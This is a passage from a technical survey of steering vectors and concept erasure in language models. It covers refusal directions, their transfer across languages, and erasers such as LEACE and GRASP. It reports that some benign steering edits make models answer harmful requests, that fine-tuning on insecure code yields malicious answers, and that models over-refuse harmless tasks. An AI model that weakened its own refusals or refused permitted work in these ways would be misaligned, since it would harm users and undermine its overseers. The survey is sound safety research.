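Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on new prompts. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, and two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each dataset, they built a steering vector by taking the mean activation for answers that show the trait and subtracting the mean activation for the other answers. They added this vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much the model favoured the trait answer, using the difference between the two answers' logits. They call the slope of this difference against strength the dataset's "steerability". With a slope of 2, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 7.4.

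Each shift came from inserting instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. In two of the four shifts, the vector came from ordinary prompts, and the new instruction appeared in the user's message. In the other two, the vector came from prompts whose system message (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged or discouraged the trait, and the user's message in the test prompts did the opposite.

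Datasets that steered well on familiar prompts usually steered well on the changed ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if the new instructions halved every effect. The average effect did fall, particularly in Qwen.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77 on familiar prompts and 0.59 on changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model. We would expect this if vectors inherit correlations from the data. In the pathogen example, the developer would have got the same mixture of topic and vocabulary from any model with separate directions for them.

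Averages hid large differences between inputs. In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half the inputs the wrong way, even without a shift. Some of this variation depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the trait answer was labeled A or B, although the researchers had balanced the labels in the data they used to build the vector. The effect of adding the same vector therefore depended on the rest of the prompt, which violates assumption 3, that later layers use the edited feature in the same way.

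Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. This is inconvenient for safety because developers often want an edit to work where the model's behaviour has changed for the worse.

Braun lists several possible reasons for poor generalization. The steering strength needed may vary from prompt to prompt. Adding the vector may push activations into a region that later layers weren't trained on, or the arrangement of activations may change with topic, style or task. Tan and colleagues' results don't distinguish these explanations. Because they measured which answer a model chose rather than whether it refused a request in its own words, a developer can't use their results to predict how far a refusal vector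 will transfer.

### Eleven refusal directions with similar effects

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, lacks necessary information, or asks for something a text model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a separate refusal vector for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Vectors for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

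The researchers then added each vector while three models answered the same 200 prompts, half of which they should have refused. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and vector, the model refused at least 85% of the prompts it should have refused and at least 85% of the benign ones. Steering did transfer to a new kind of prompt, since a vector built from requests that were impossible to fulfil also made the models refuse dangerous requests. But accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% before steering.

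Accuracy has to be 50% when a model refuses everything, so these figures alone can't show that the vectors are equally indiscriminate. The results at lower strengths are more informative, and the two refusal rates rose together there too. The test was also unusually hard, because Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model was wrong on half of them. The gap between the two groups might be wider with ordinary requests, such as those for cake recipes.

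Vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect if they share a component. Suppose each vector has length one and is the sum of a shared part, of length c along a common direction, and a unique part perpendicular to that direction and to the other vectors' unique parts. The cosine similarity of any two vectors is then c². A similarity of 0.5 gives c ≈ 0.71, so adding either vector at strength 10 moves the activation 7.1 units along the shared direction. If that direction triggers refusal, both vectors will make the model refuse.

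The parts of the vectors that aren't shared seem to affect the wording of refusals. Vectors from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it isn't human, while vectors from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. SAE features were similarly divided, with a small set shared across the kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few. Steering with ten selected features also usually raised both refusal rates. The features for help with crimes worked especially badly in Llama, which refused 98% of the benign prompts and only 59% of the others.

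In experiments, removing the direction for one kind of refusal often left other kinds intact, which suggests that the shared part is not the whole mechanism. Adding a vector can therefore be enough to cause refusal even if the model has other ways to produce it.

If a developer wants to increase refusals of harmful requests only, assumption 2, that the edit moves one feature, fails here. The vector may contain something specific to harm, but it also contains a general tendency to refuse, which acts on every prompt.

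### From English to other languages

Translation is a useful test because, if done well, it changes a prompt's language without changing the request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Adding the English refusal vector to Gemma-2-9B reduced its compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most of these languages. Vectors built from German or Thai prompts worked about as well. The refusal directions of different languages were also nearly parallel.

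Yoruba was the exception, as the English vector only halved the rate at which Gemma answered harmful requests. Without steering, Gemma answered more than half of them in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to three more languages with little training data, using Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Model | Harmful requests answered before | After adding the English vector | Drop in percentage points | Share of the failures removed |
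|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5-14B | 24% | 1% | 23 | 96% |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 41% | 47 | 53% |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 43% | 49 | 53% |
| Yoruba | Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 28% | 30 | 52% |

Whether the edit survived depends on how survival is measured. In English, Qwen answered only 4.9% of the harmful requests before steering, so the vector could lower that rate by at most 4.9 points. In Bashkir, it lowered the rate by 47 points, but the model still answered 41% of harmful requests. If survival is the effect on new prompts divided by the effect on old ones, the edit did more than nine times as well in Bashkir as in English. Developers should report the remaining failures alongside any such ratio.

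These experiments measured the vector's effect on harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Joad and colleagues' results make this a serious concern.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures in other languages to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which they measured with silhouette scores. These scores compare each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found good separation in most of the 23 languages they tested. They built a harmfulness direction from the ten languages with the most web text. In most languages, a random harmful prompt lay further along this direction than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. Yet the three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful prompts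 in those ten languages and only 43.9% in the six with the least web text, which included Swahili.

The two findings are compatible. A silhouette score uses distances in the whole activation space, where most of the variation may have nothing to do with harm, whereas the second test only requires harmful prompts to score higher than harmless ones along one direction. Aziz and colleagues also found that harmful prompts in the low-resource languages had lower scores along this direction. Suppose harmful English prompts score 8, harmless ones score 2, and the model refuses above 5. If the Swahili scores are 4 and 1, the harmful prompts still score higher, but the model refuses none of them. Adding 2 units would make it refuse the harmful Swahili prompts but not the harmless ones. Adding half a unit might be enough for borderline English prompts, but the model would still not refuse the harmful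 Swahili ones.

In the experiments, prompts in low-resource languages needed larger additions of the refusal direction to reach their highest refusal rates. This is mainly a failure of assumption 4, that new data stay in the range the developer has checked. The direction carries over, but the strength chosen on English prompts may not. The model still answered some prompts after the addition, possibly because its later layers don't use the direction in the same way for those prompts, contrary to assumption 3.

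### A module for harm, or a common way out?

A refusal vector that works in many settings could act on a late step that all refusals share. Adding the vector would then trigger refusal whether or not the model had detected harm in the prompt. In that case, the vector's transfer would be evidence for a common output pathway, but not for a separate representation of harmful intent.

Ivanova's results favour this explanation. In Qwen, the refusal directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts diverged from the English one and had little reliable effect on any language, but the English vector roughly halved the failures in both languages. This is probably because a difference of means contains a refusal component only if the model responds differently to the two sets of prompts. In Bashkir, the model answered 88% of the harmful prompts, so there was little refusal to measure. The English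 vector could still affect the output pathway because its effect did not depend on the model recognizing harm in the Bashkir prompt.

Different models may even share such a pathway. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) averages refusal directions from other models and applies the result to Mistral, on two benchmarks that were not used to build it. At the highest strength, refusals on JailbreakBench rose from 33% to 65%, compared with 54% for a vector built from Mistral itself. A random vector also raised them to 47%, so nearly half of the increase may not have been specific to refusal. On XSTest, refusals rose from 86% to 100%. That benchmark pairs unsafe questions with safe ones that resemble them, so if the experiment used both kinds, the model was refusing every safe question too.

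In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3-7B and copied parts of one request's activations into the other. The copied parts lay along directions that represent moral content. Copying one direction reproduced 5% of the full effect on the model's moral judgment, and copying 16 reproduced 66%. For refusal, the figures were 3% and 24%, and the effect stopped growing after about three directions. OLMo therefore seems to represent more about right and wrong than its refusals depend on. However, the sample was small, and a confidence interval for the overall difference between judgment and refusal included zero.

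In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from each model, accuracy on moral judgments barely changed in OLMo (0.75 to 0.73) but fell from 0.75 to 0.60 in Llama, where removing random directions had almost no effect. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were inconclusive on how much moral content its refusals use, and the evidence for GPT-OSS-20B was only correlational. OLMo also refused only a quarter of the test requests before any edit, so it is a weak example of a well-defended model. Still, the comparison shows that an edit that satisfies assumption 2 in one model may violate it in another. The experiment did not test an edit on a new distribution of prompts.

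A common pathway gives some support to the computational meaning of "modular", one of the three, because it suggests that part of the network specializes in refusal. It gives little support to the idea that activations keep harmful intent separate from other factors. To support that idea, an experiment would have to show that an edit changes refusals of harmful requests without changing other refusals, in both the old and new settings. The refusal case study on causal differentiating concepts found promising coordinates for harmfulness but did not steer with them.

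### Can steering be limited to harmful requests?

If a refusal vector doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a separate mechanism has to control when it is applied. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods for this. CAST checks the activation pattern before adding a refusal vector, and SafeSwitch uses a trained probe for the same purpose. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to where an activation lies along directions for harmfulness and refusal. AlphaSteer learns an addition that depends on the input and is close to zero for benign prompts.

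Aziz and colleagues built a version for languages with little training data. Their classifier uses ten directions from the high-resource languages, and they calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. The method adds the harmfulness direction if the classifier flags a prompt and removes it otherwise. They scored each method by the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. Averaged over the six low-resource languages, their method scored 54.5, CAST 33.6 and AdaSteer 6.8. The unedited models refused 43.9% of harmful and 9.8% of harmless prompts, a score of about 34, so CAST gave essentially no improvement and AdaSteer did much worse than no edit. CAST and AdaSteer had the same examples from the target language, but they were not designed for this task.

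The improvement is substantial, but the calibration and test prompts came from the same dataset. The researchers tested the classifier alone on two other safety benchmarks. With at most one calibration example, the best version for Gemma averaged 93% accuracy across harmful and harmless prompts on one benchmark and 90% on the other. For Llama, the classifier with several directions reached only 77% and 71% after calibration.

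Even 90% accuracy may be too low for ordinary use. If one request in a hundred is harmful and the classifier errs equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, it would flag about 0.9 harmful requests and 9.9 harmless ones per hundred, so more than nine in ten flagged requests would be harmless. The vocabulary filter in the pathogen example became less reliable for the same reason when the topic became rarer.

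Over-refusal, where a model refuses a safe request, may need its own condition. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment. The model sometimes refused these harmless tasks because the sentence mentioned something violent. The direction for refusing harmful requests was fairly consistent across tasks, while the over-refusal direction varied with the task and had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction.

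This makes a single correction imprecise. Weakening the general refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it also cut correct refusals from 65% to 20%. An edit that depended on the task eliminated over-refusal but left correct refusals at 30%, so the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals. Assumption 1 fails for over-refusal because no single feature seems to match it in every task.

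Maskey and colleagues' main comparison used only 48 examples of over-refusal, all from translation and sentiment analysis, although they found similar patterns in a larger set of 12 tasks. They also pooled prompts from several tasks to find the harmful-refusal direction. A stricter test of transfer would build the vector from some tasks and apply it to the others.

### Harmless edits that weaken refusal

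Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, and refusal has to survive those edits too. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors using only benign data, one to make models reply in JSON, a structured text format, and another to make them refuse fewer harmless requests. They then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, without rewording them.

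In Llama-2-7B, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74%, and the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to 11.5%. The compliance vector had a worse tradeoff in Llama-3-8B, where it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, because the compliance vector is the reverse of a refusal vector, even though it came from benign prompts. The JSON result is more worrying, since a developer has no obvious reason to run safety tests after changing the output format.

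Xiong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the model refuses when w·h is above a threshold, where w is a direction for harmfulness and h is the activation. Adding αv to h changes this score by α(w·v) for every prompt. If w·v = −0.3 and α = 4, every score falls by 1.2, and a harmful request that was 1 unit above the threshold no longer triggers a refusal. Harmless requests were already below the threshold, so the developer would not find the problem by testing on harmless data. The edit violates assumption 2 because it changes the harmfulness score as well as the format. Assumption 4 also fails, because the harmful requests lie outside the range that the developer checked.

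As evidence, the researchers plotted activations in two dimensions and found that steering moved 58% to 61% of harmful prompts across a line into the harmless region. Such plots distort distances, and the percentages were nearly the same for the two vectors even though compliance steering generally did more damage. Another part of the explanation is that steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that opens with a JSON bracket is already past the point where an apology usually appears, and the model tends to continue as it began. In that case, the format edit interferes with the output pathway without necessarily changing how the model represents the request.

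Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how much steering vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy overlap with the refusal direction. They steered six models with these vectors and recorded how often the models gave unsafe answers. On plainly worded harmful requests, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the changes were larger under adversarial prompts. In one adversarial setting, the cosine similarity between a trait's vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vector's effect in five of the models. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made the models less safe. In the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, the similarity did not predict a vector's effect.

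Subtracting this overlap from each vector typically removed only 15% to 25% of the effect in the five larger models. It should have removed nearly all of the effect if the overlap were the whole cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, as Joad and colleagues' removal experiments also indicate, or that later layers restore the subtracted part. A developer can therefore use the overlap as an easily computed warning before deployment, but can't ensure a vector is safe by making it perpendicular to one refusal direction.

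Xiong and colleagues also tried including harmful prompts in the data used to build the compliance vector. In preliminary tests, this reduced the loss of refusals and kept the benefit on harmless requests. It is an open question whether the protection extends to kinds of harmful request missing from those data.

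## Does a concept erased on one dataset stay erased on another?

A developer may want to remove a concept from a model's activations rather than steer with it. For example, a model can't act on a user's gender if its later layers receive no information about it. Concept erasure transforms activations so that nobody can read the concept from them. The best-known method comes with a proof that it works, but the proof covers only the data on which the developer fitted the eraser. On other data, the concept can become readable again, even if the model represents every factor separately.

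### How LEACE erases a concept

Least-squares concept erasure comes from *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues. Let Z be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. Let μ be the average activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and c the list of covariances between Z and each coordinate. For a single concept, if Σ is invertible, LEACE amounts to

h → h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

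The first bracket is the best linear prediction of Z from the activation, relative to Z's average. LEACE therefore estimates how strongly the concept is present and subtracts a matching multiple of c. Afterwards, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with Z. Of the many transformations that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

If a concept has zero covariance with the activations, no linear classifier can predict it from them better than a constant guess. For a yes-or-no concept, zero covariance means that the two groups have the same average activation. A linear classifier's score is w·h + b, so its average score is also the same in both groups. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. A classifier that ignores the activation and gives every example that score therefore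 does at least as well. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that linear classifiers can do better than a constant guess whenever the averages differ.

LEACE's guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every harmless prompt and either 1 or −1, equally often, for harmful ones. Both groups average 0, but a classifier that takes the absolute value can tell them apart. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they might use information that LEACE leaves behind. To test how much models depend on linearly encoded information, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer in turn. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. Part of speech is a very broad concept, and they call for tests of how erasing narrower concepts affects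 behaviour.

Another experiment used LEACE to erase gender from the last layer of BERT, a text encoder, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. A classifier's accuracy at naming the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the erased activations. LEACE makes the average activations for men and women equal over the whole dataset, but not necessarily within each profession.

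### What a shift does to the erased concept

Suppose an activation is the pair (Z, S), where Z is the concept to erase and S is a companion factor, as topic and technical vocabulary were in the pathogen example. Let both vary continuously with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. (For continuous concepts, the LEACE guarantee covers linear predictions scored by squared error.) The covariances with Z are c = (1, 0.8), and the best linear prediction of Z is Z itself, so LEACE gives

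(Z, S) − Z·(1, 0.8) = (0, S − 0.8Z)

The covariance of the surviving coordinate with Z is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so a linear predictor can't use it to predict Z. If Z and S are independent in new data, the covariance becomes 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and the variance becomes 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, so the correlation with Z is −0.8/√1.64 ≈ −0.62. A linear predictor could then explain 39% of the variation in Z, because LEACE still subtracts the amount of S that accompanied Z in the original data.

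The developer could instead delete only the Z coordinate, which leaves (0, S). The leak, which is the correlation between Z and the remaining coordinate, is then 0.8 before the shift and 0 after it. The table compares the leaks from the two edits under other shifts.

| Correlation of Z and S in the new data | Leak after LEACE | Leak after deleting Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no shift) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.6 |
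| 0.4 | −0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.62 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.94 | −0.8 |

LEACE leaks less than deletion as long as the correlation stays above 0.4, half its original value, and more below that. A developer who expects only mild shifts might therefore prefer LEACE.

A more powerful eraser would not prevent the leak. If Z and S are jointly Gaussian, zero correlation implies independence, so before the shift even a perfect nonlinear classifier could not extract any information about Z from S − 0.8Z, yet Z still becomes detectable after the shift.

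### Erasing information or removing a mechanism

LEACE prevents anyone from predicting Z linearly from what remains of the original data, whereas deletion removes the mechanism by which Z itself affects the later layers. We can see the difference by changing Z in a single prompt while holding S fixed. After deletion, the activation does not change. After LEACE, raising Z by 1 lowers the surviving coordinate by 0.8, even though that coordinate represented only S before the edit.

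Identifiability helps with removing a mechanism but not with erasing information. Linear identifiability isn't enough to delete Z, because the developer has to know which coordinate represents it. LEACE needs only labels for Z. If we apply any invertible linear mixing to the coordinates and refit LEACE, the result is the same mixing of (0, S − 0.8Z), which leaks exactly as much about Z as the unmixed version, both before and after the shift. Better-separated features therefore don't make LEACE more durable.

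Erasing information is the right aim for a hospital that wants to share one fixed dataset without revealing who had a certain treatment. For a safety edit that has to work under new correlations, removing the mechanism is closer to the right aim. But later layers can still infer the concept Z from another feature S wherever the two occur together. For example, a model that has lost its feature for a pathogen could still guess the topic from the vocabulary.

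### Concepts that survive within groups

A shift can also expose an erased concept by changing which cases appear. If every new prompt had the same value of S, the coordinate S − 0.8Z would reveal Z exactly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of leak in chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

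They prove that, with such an association, no eraser can make a concept linearly unreadable both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis. A linear score for pneumothorax that carries no further information about tubes would still average higher on images with a tube, because more of those patients have the condition. LEACE forces the average to be the same with and without a tube. A score that still helps predict pneumothorax must therefore offset the difference, for example by being lower for patients with tubes than for others with the same diagnosis, which reveals the tubes within each diagnostic group.

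He and colleagues measured leakage with AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After LEACE, a linear classifier trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5. The formula guarantees this result, so it provides no evidence about other data. On new patients, their best attack reached 0.771 among people with the same diagnosis, and a linear attack reached 0.606. Some of this leakage came from estimation error. But even when they fitted LEACE on the same images they attacked, a linear classifier reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other.

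Their alternative erases the concept separately within each diagnosis group and leaves the overall association in place. It leaked about as much as LEACE within groups (0.767) but preserved far more of the task. A linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE, but only to 0.865 after the alternative. The alternative's linear guarantee also doesn't depend on how common the diagnosis is, so it should survive a shift that changes only that. He and colleagues did not test a shift, since their held-out patients came from the same hospital.

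They also tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in celebrity photographs, using four image models. On new faces, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. LEACE therefore still worked well against linear classifiers on new data from the same source, but offered little protection against nonlinear ones.

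### Can a probe show what to remove?

Before LEACE, the usual way to erase a concept was to train a probe for it and remove the direction the probe used. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can fail even when the model already keeps the concept's features separate from its main-task features and the concept's features alone are enough for a perfect probe. The probe will still use the main-task features if they also predict the concept for the few examples nearest the decision boundary.

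The reason is that common training methods tend to produce the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Suppose each example is a point (Z, S), where Z is the concept and S is a main-task feature, and the nearest examples are (1, 1) with the concept and (−1, −1) without it. A boundary that uses only Z is 1 unit from each, while one that uses Z and S equally is √2 ≈ 1.41 units away, so the probe uses both. Removing the probe's direction turns (Z, S) into ((Z − S)/2, (S − Z)/2), which mixes two features that were separate. The edit then violates assumption 2, that it moves only one feature, even though assumption 1 holds perfectly.

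Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats this procedure, training a new probe after each removal. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would delete everything. On four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the main-task features as their correlation with the concept rose, until the main classifier did no better than chance. When they applied INLP to a classifier that had not used the concept at all, the resulting classifier either used the concept or was less accurate. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained to keep a probe from detecting the concept, also failed to remove all the concept's features.

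Part of this criticism doesn't apply to LEACE, because it computes its direction from covariances instead of training a probe. It also removes far fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT by removing 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and didn't erase them completely. But LEACE still disturbs correlated features, as the example with Z and S shows.

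*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) returns to probes but restricts the edits. It trains a probe, a small neural network, to predict the concept and calculates which change to each activation would most affect the prediction. It then finds the most similar activations from ordinary inputs and keeps only the part of the change that lies along directions in which those neighbours vary. It also limits the size of the change to a fraction of the distance to the neighbours. The process repeats many times, with a new probe every eight rounds. These limits are intended to keep edited activations close to ones the model produces naturally, so that they retain their other information.

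They tested 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), and the other 80 used photographs. For each concept, they also measured accuracy on a related concept, such as profession for gender. The table shows the language model results when that accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 3 percentage points. Leakage is how much more accurate a new nonlinear probe is than always guessing the more common class.

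| Method | Average leakage (points) | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 of 39 |
| Strongest version of MANCE, which starts with LEACE | 0.0 | 37 of 39 |
| The same without the restriction to natural directions | 9.8 | 30 of 39 |

The last row suggests that staying near natural activations matters, since the same kind of probe did much worse without that restriction. The averages are probably somewhat optimistic, because Avitan and colleagues reported the round with the least leakage on the test data for each setting. They acknowledge that a failed probe doesn't guarantee the information is gone.

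MANCE therefore addresses the complaint about collateral damage better than the complaint about probes. Its training and test data came from the same datasets, so whether the erasure survives distribution shift remains untested. The method estimates the natural directions less accurately where data are sparse, and activations from new kinds of prompt may have no close neighbours among those the developer collected. Even where the estimate is good, the method aims to erase information from one distribution, so a change in correlations could undo the erasure, as it does with LEACE.

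### Erasers on data from elsewhere

In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), Fan, Tian and colleagues applied erasers to data not used to fit them. The data were document embeddings, lists of numbers that are supposed to be similar when two texts are about the same thing, but that also reflect a text's language or source. Erasing language with LEACE helped one model match German and Italian summaries of the same Swiss court case. The correct summary came first in 83% of searches, up from 18%.

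Fan and colleagues then tested two erasers on existing benchmarks for legal search, news search and sentence similarity. One eraser had been fitted on congressional bills and newspaper articles, the other on two sources of legal summaries. Performance hardly changed, which suggests the erasers have few side effects under a real shift, something few studies of edits measure. But they did not check whether a text's source was still unreadable in the new data, and an eraser that did nothing would also have left performance unchanged. Each eraser also removes only one direction, so it may have had little chance to do damage.

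A second experiment deliberately changed the correlations. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE, which removes all covariance between the activations and a concept, as LEACE does, but must also leave the activations' covariance with a chosen task unchanged. They trained classifiers to recognize professors from biographies, using data in which being a professor was correlated with being male to varying degrees, and tested them on data without that correlation. They did the same for toxic comments, with the comment's language as the erased concept.

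As the association in the training data grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both on average and on the combination of task and concept where each classifier did worst. This is direct evidence that the choice of eraser affects performance after a correlation shift. But the advantage depends on how the classifier is trained. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions with either eraser, because both remove the same direction and differ only in how they arrange what is left.

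For the same reason, SPLICE doesn't prevent the leak in the worked example. If it preserves the covariance with S, it turns (Z, S) into (0.8, 1) × (S − 0.8Z)/0.36. The result is a rescaled copy of what LEACE leaves, so its correlation with Z after the shift is again −0.62.

SPLICE can have a larger effect in a language model whose later weights stay fixed. Holstege and colleagues applied it to the last layer of three Llama models to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is female. They measured how much the stereotype score and the factual score each multiplied the odds of the model continuing with "he" instead of "she", so a value of 1 means no effect. In Llama 2 7B, the value for stereotypes was 3.59 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE, so both edits slightly reversed the stereotype. The value for facts went from 15.71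 to 12.14 with LEACE and 24.27 with SPLICE. Although SPLICE is designed to preserve the factual association, it strengthened it by more than LEACE weakened it. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers.

### Removing a misleading cue

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted mechanism from a classifier. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then found the SAE features that most affected the classifier's output, and a person judged from examples which ones concerned gender. Deleting those features raised accuracy on gender-balanced data from about 62% to 88%. Retraining the classifier without them on the same biased data raised it to 93%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced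 data.

This experiment includes a strong correlation shift, and the edit still worked under it. The result fits the worked example, in which deleting Z works when its association with S disappears. The edit doesn't require one feature per concept, because the person can delete several. But the person has to recognize all the important ones, which is easier for gender than for harmful intent. The edit also corrected a small classifier, not a model's own behaviour.

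Misleading cues can also enter through fine-tuning. For example, training a model to write insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT; Casademunt et al., 2025) removes chosen concept directions from the activations during training, so the model has to learn the task without them. The developer must first find the directions and decide which are unwanted.

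Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that the model may need such a concept for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, leaves the concept in place and tries to stop fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more. They assume that every training example pushes a weight matrix in two ways. One push reflects the unwanted cue and always involves the same pair of directions, one for reading the matrix's input and one for writing its output. The other reflects the task and is spread over r pairs. Let a be the average strength of the first push and m that of the second. The strongest pair of directions in the total weight change then matches the cue's pair with a similarity of at least

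1 − 2m/(a√r) − a term that shrinks as the data grow

If the cue is five times as strong as the task and the task uses 16 pairs, the bound is 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9 with plenty of data. If the cue and task are equally strong and the task uses one pair, the bound is −1, which is uninformative. This identifiability result is modest, since it covers only finding one dominant factor without labels, not separating the rest.

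GRASP fine-tunes the model once to find the strongest pair in each adapted matrix. It then discards that run and starts again, subtracting the part of each gradient that lies along the pair. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare GRASP with published CAFT results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The middle column shows what share of the coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. The training task was to write vulnerable code, so a high score in the last column means that the model learned the task.

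| Method | Misaligned answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with directions from principal component analysis | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The shift here is large, from code to questions about other subjects. But the test used eight questions with 100 answers each, so it is stronger evidence about those questions than about others. Another reason for caution is that a version of GRASP that used labelled examples to find the direction reduced misalignment to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but the rate returned to 3.3% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model learning other directions for the same behaviour. With GRASP itself, the rate stayed at zero after two and three passes.

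Results on two smaller problems were less complete. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers on other subjects from 2.7% to 0.5%. Removing the same directions from the finished model's activations cut them further, to 0.3%, but also caused many refusals and badly damaged what the model had learned. Training on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised the share of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 34% to 47%, while with GRASP the share rose to 40%. The researchers chose all three problems because each plausibly met the assumptions of one consistent cue and a varied task. A developer with several unwanted cues or a narrow task has less reason to expect these results.

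### Damage to related concepts

Erasing a concept can also damage similar concepts. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called EraseBench to measure this in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They erased a concept such as "cat", then prompted the model for synonyms such as "kitten" and similar animals such as tigers. They used another model, CLIP, to check whether each image matched its prompt. The table shows the average percentages that did, across ten erased concepts with close lookalikes. A good eraser would have low numbers in the first two columns and a high number in the third.

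| Erasure method | Erased concept | Synonyms | Similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
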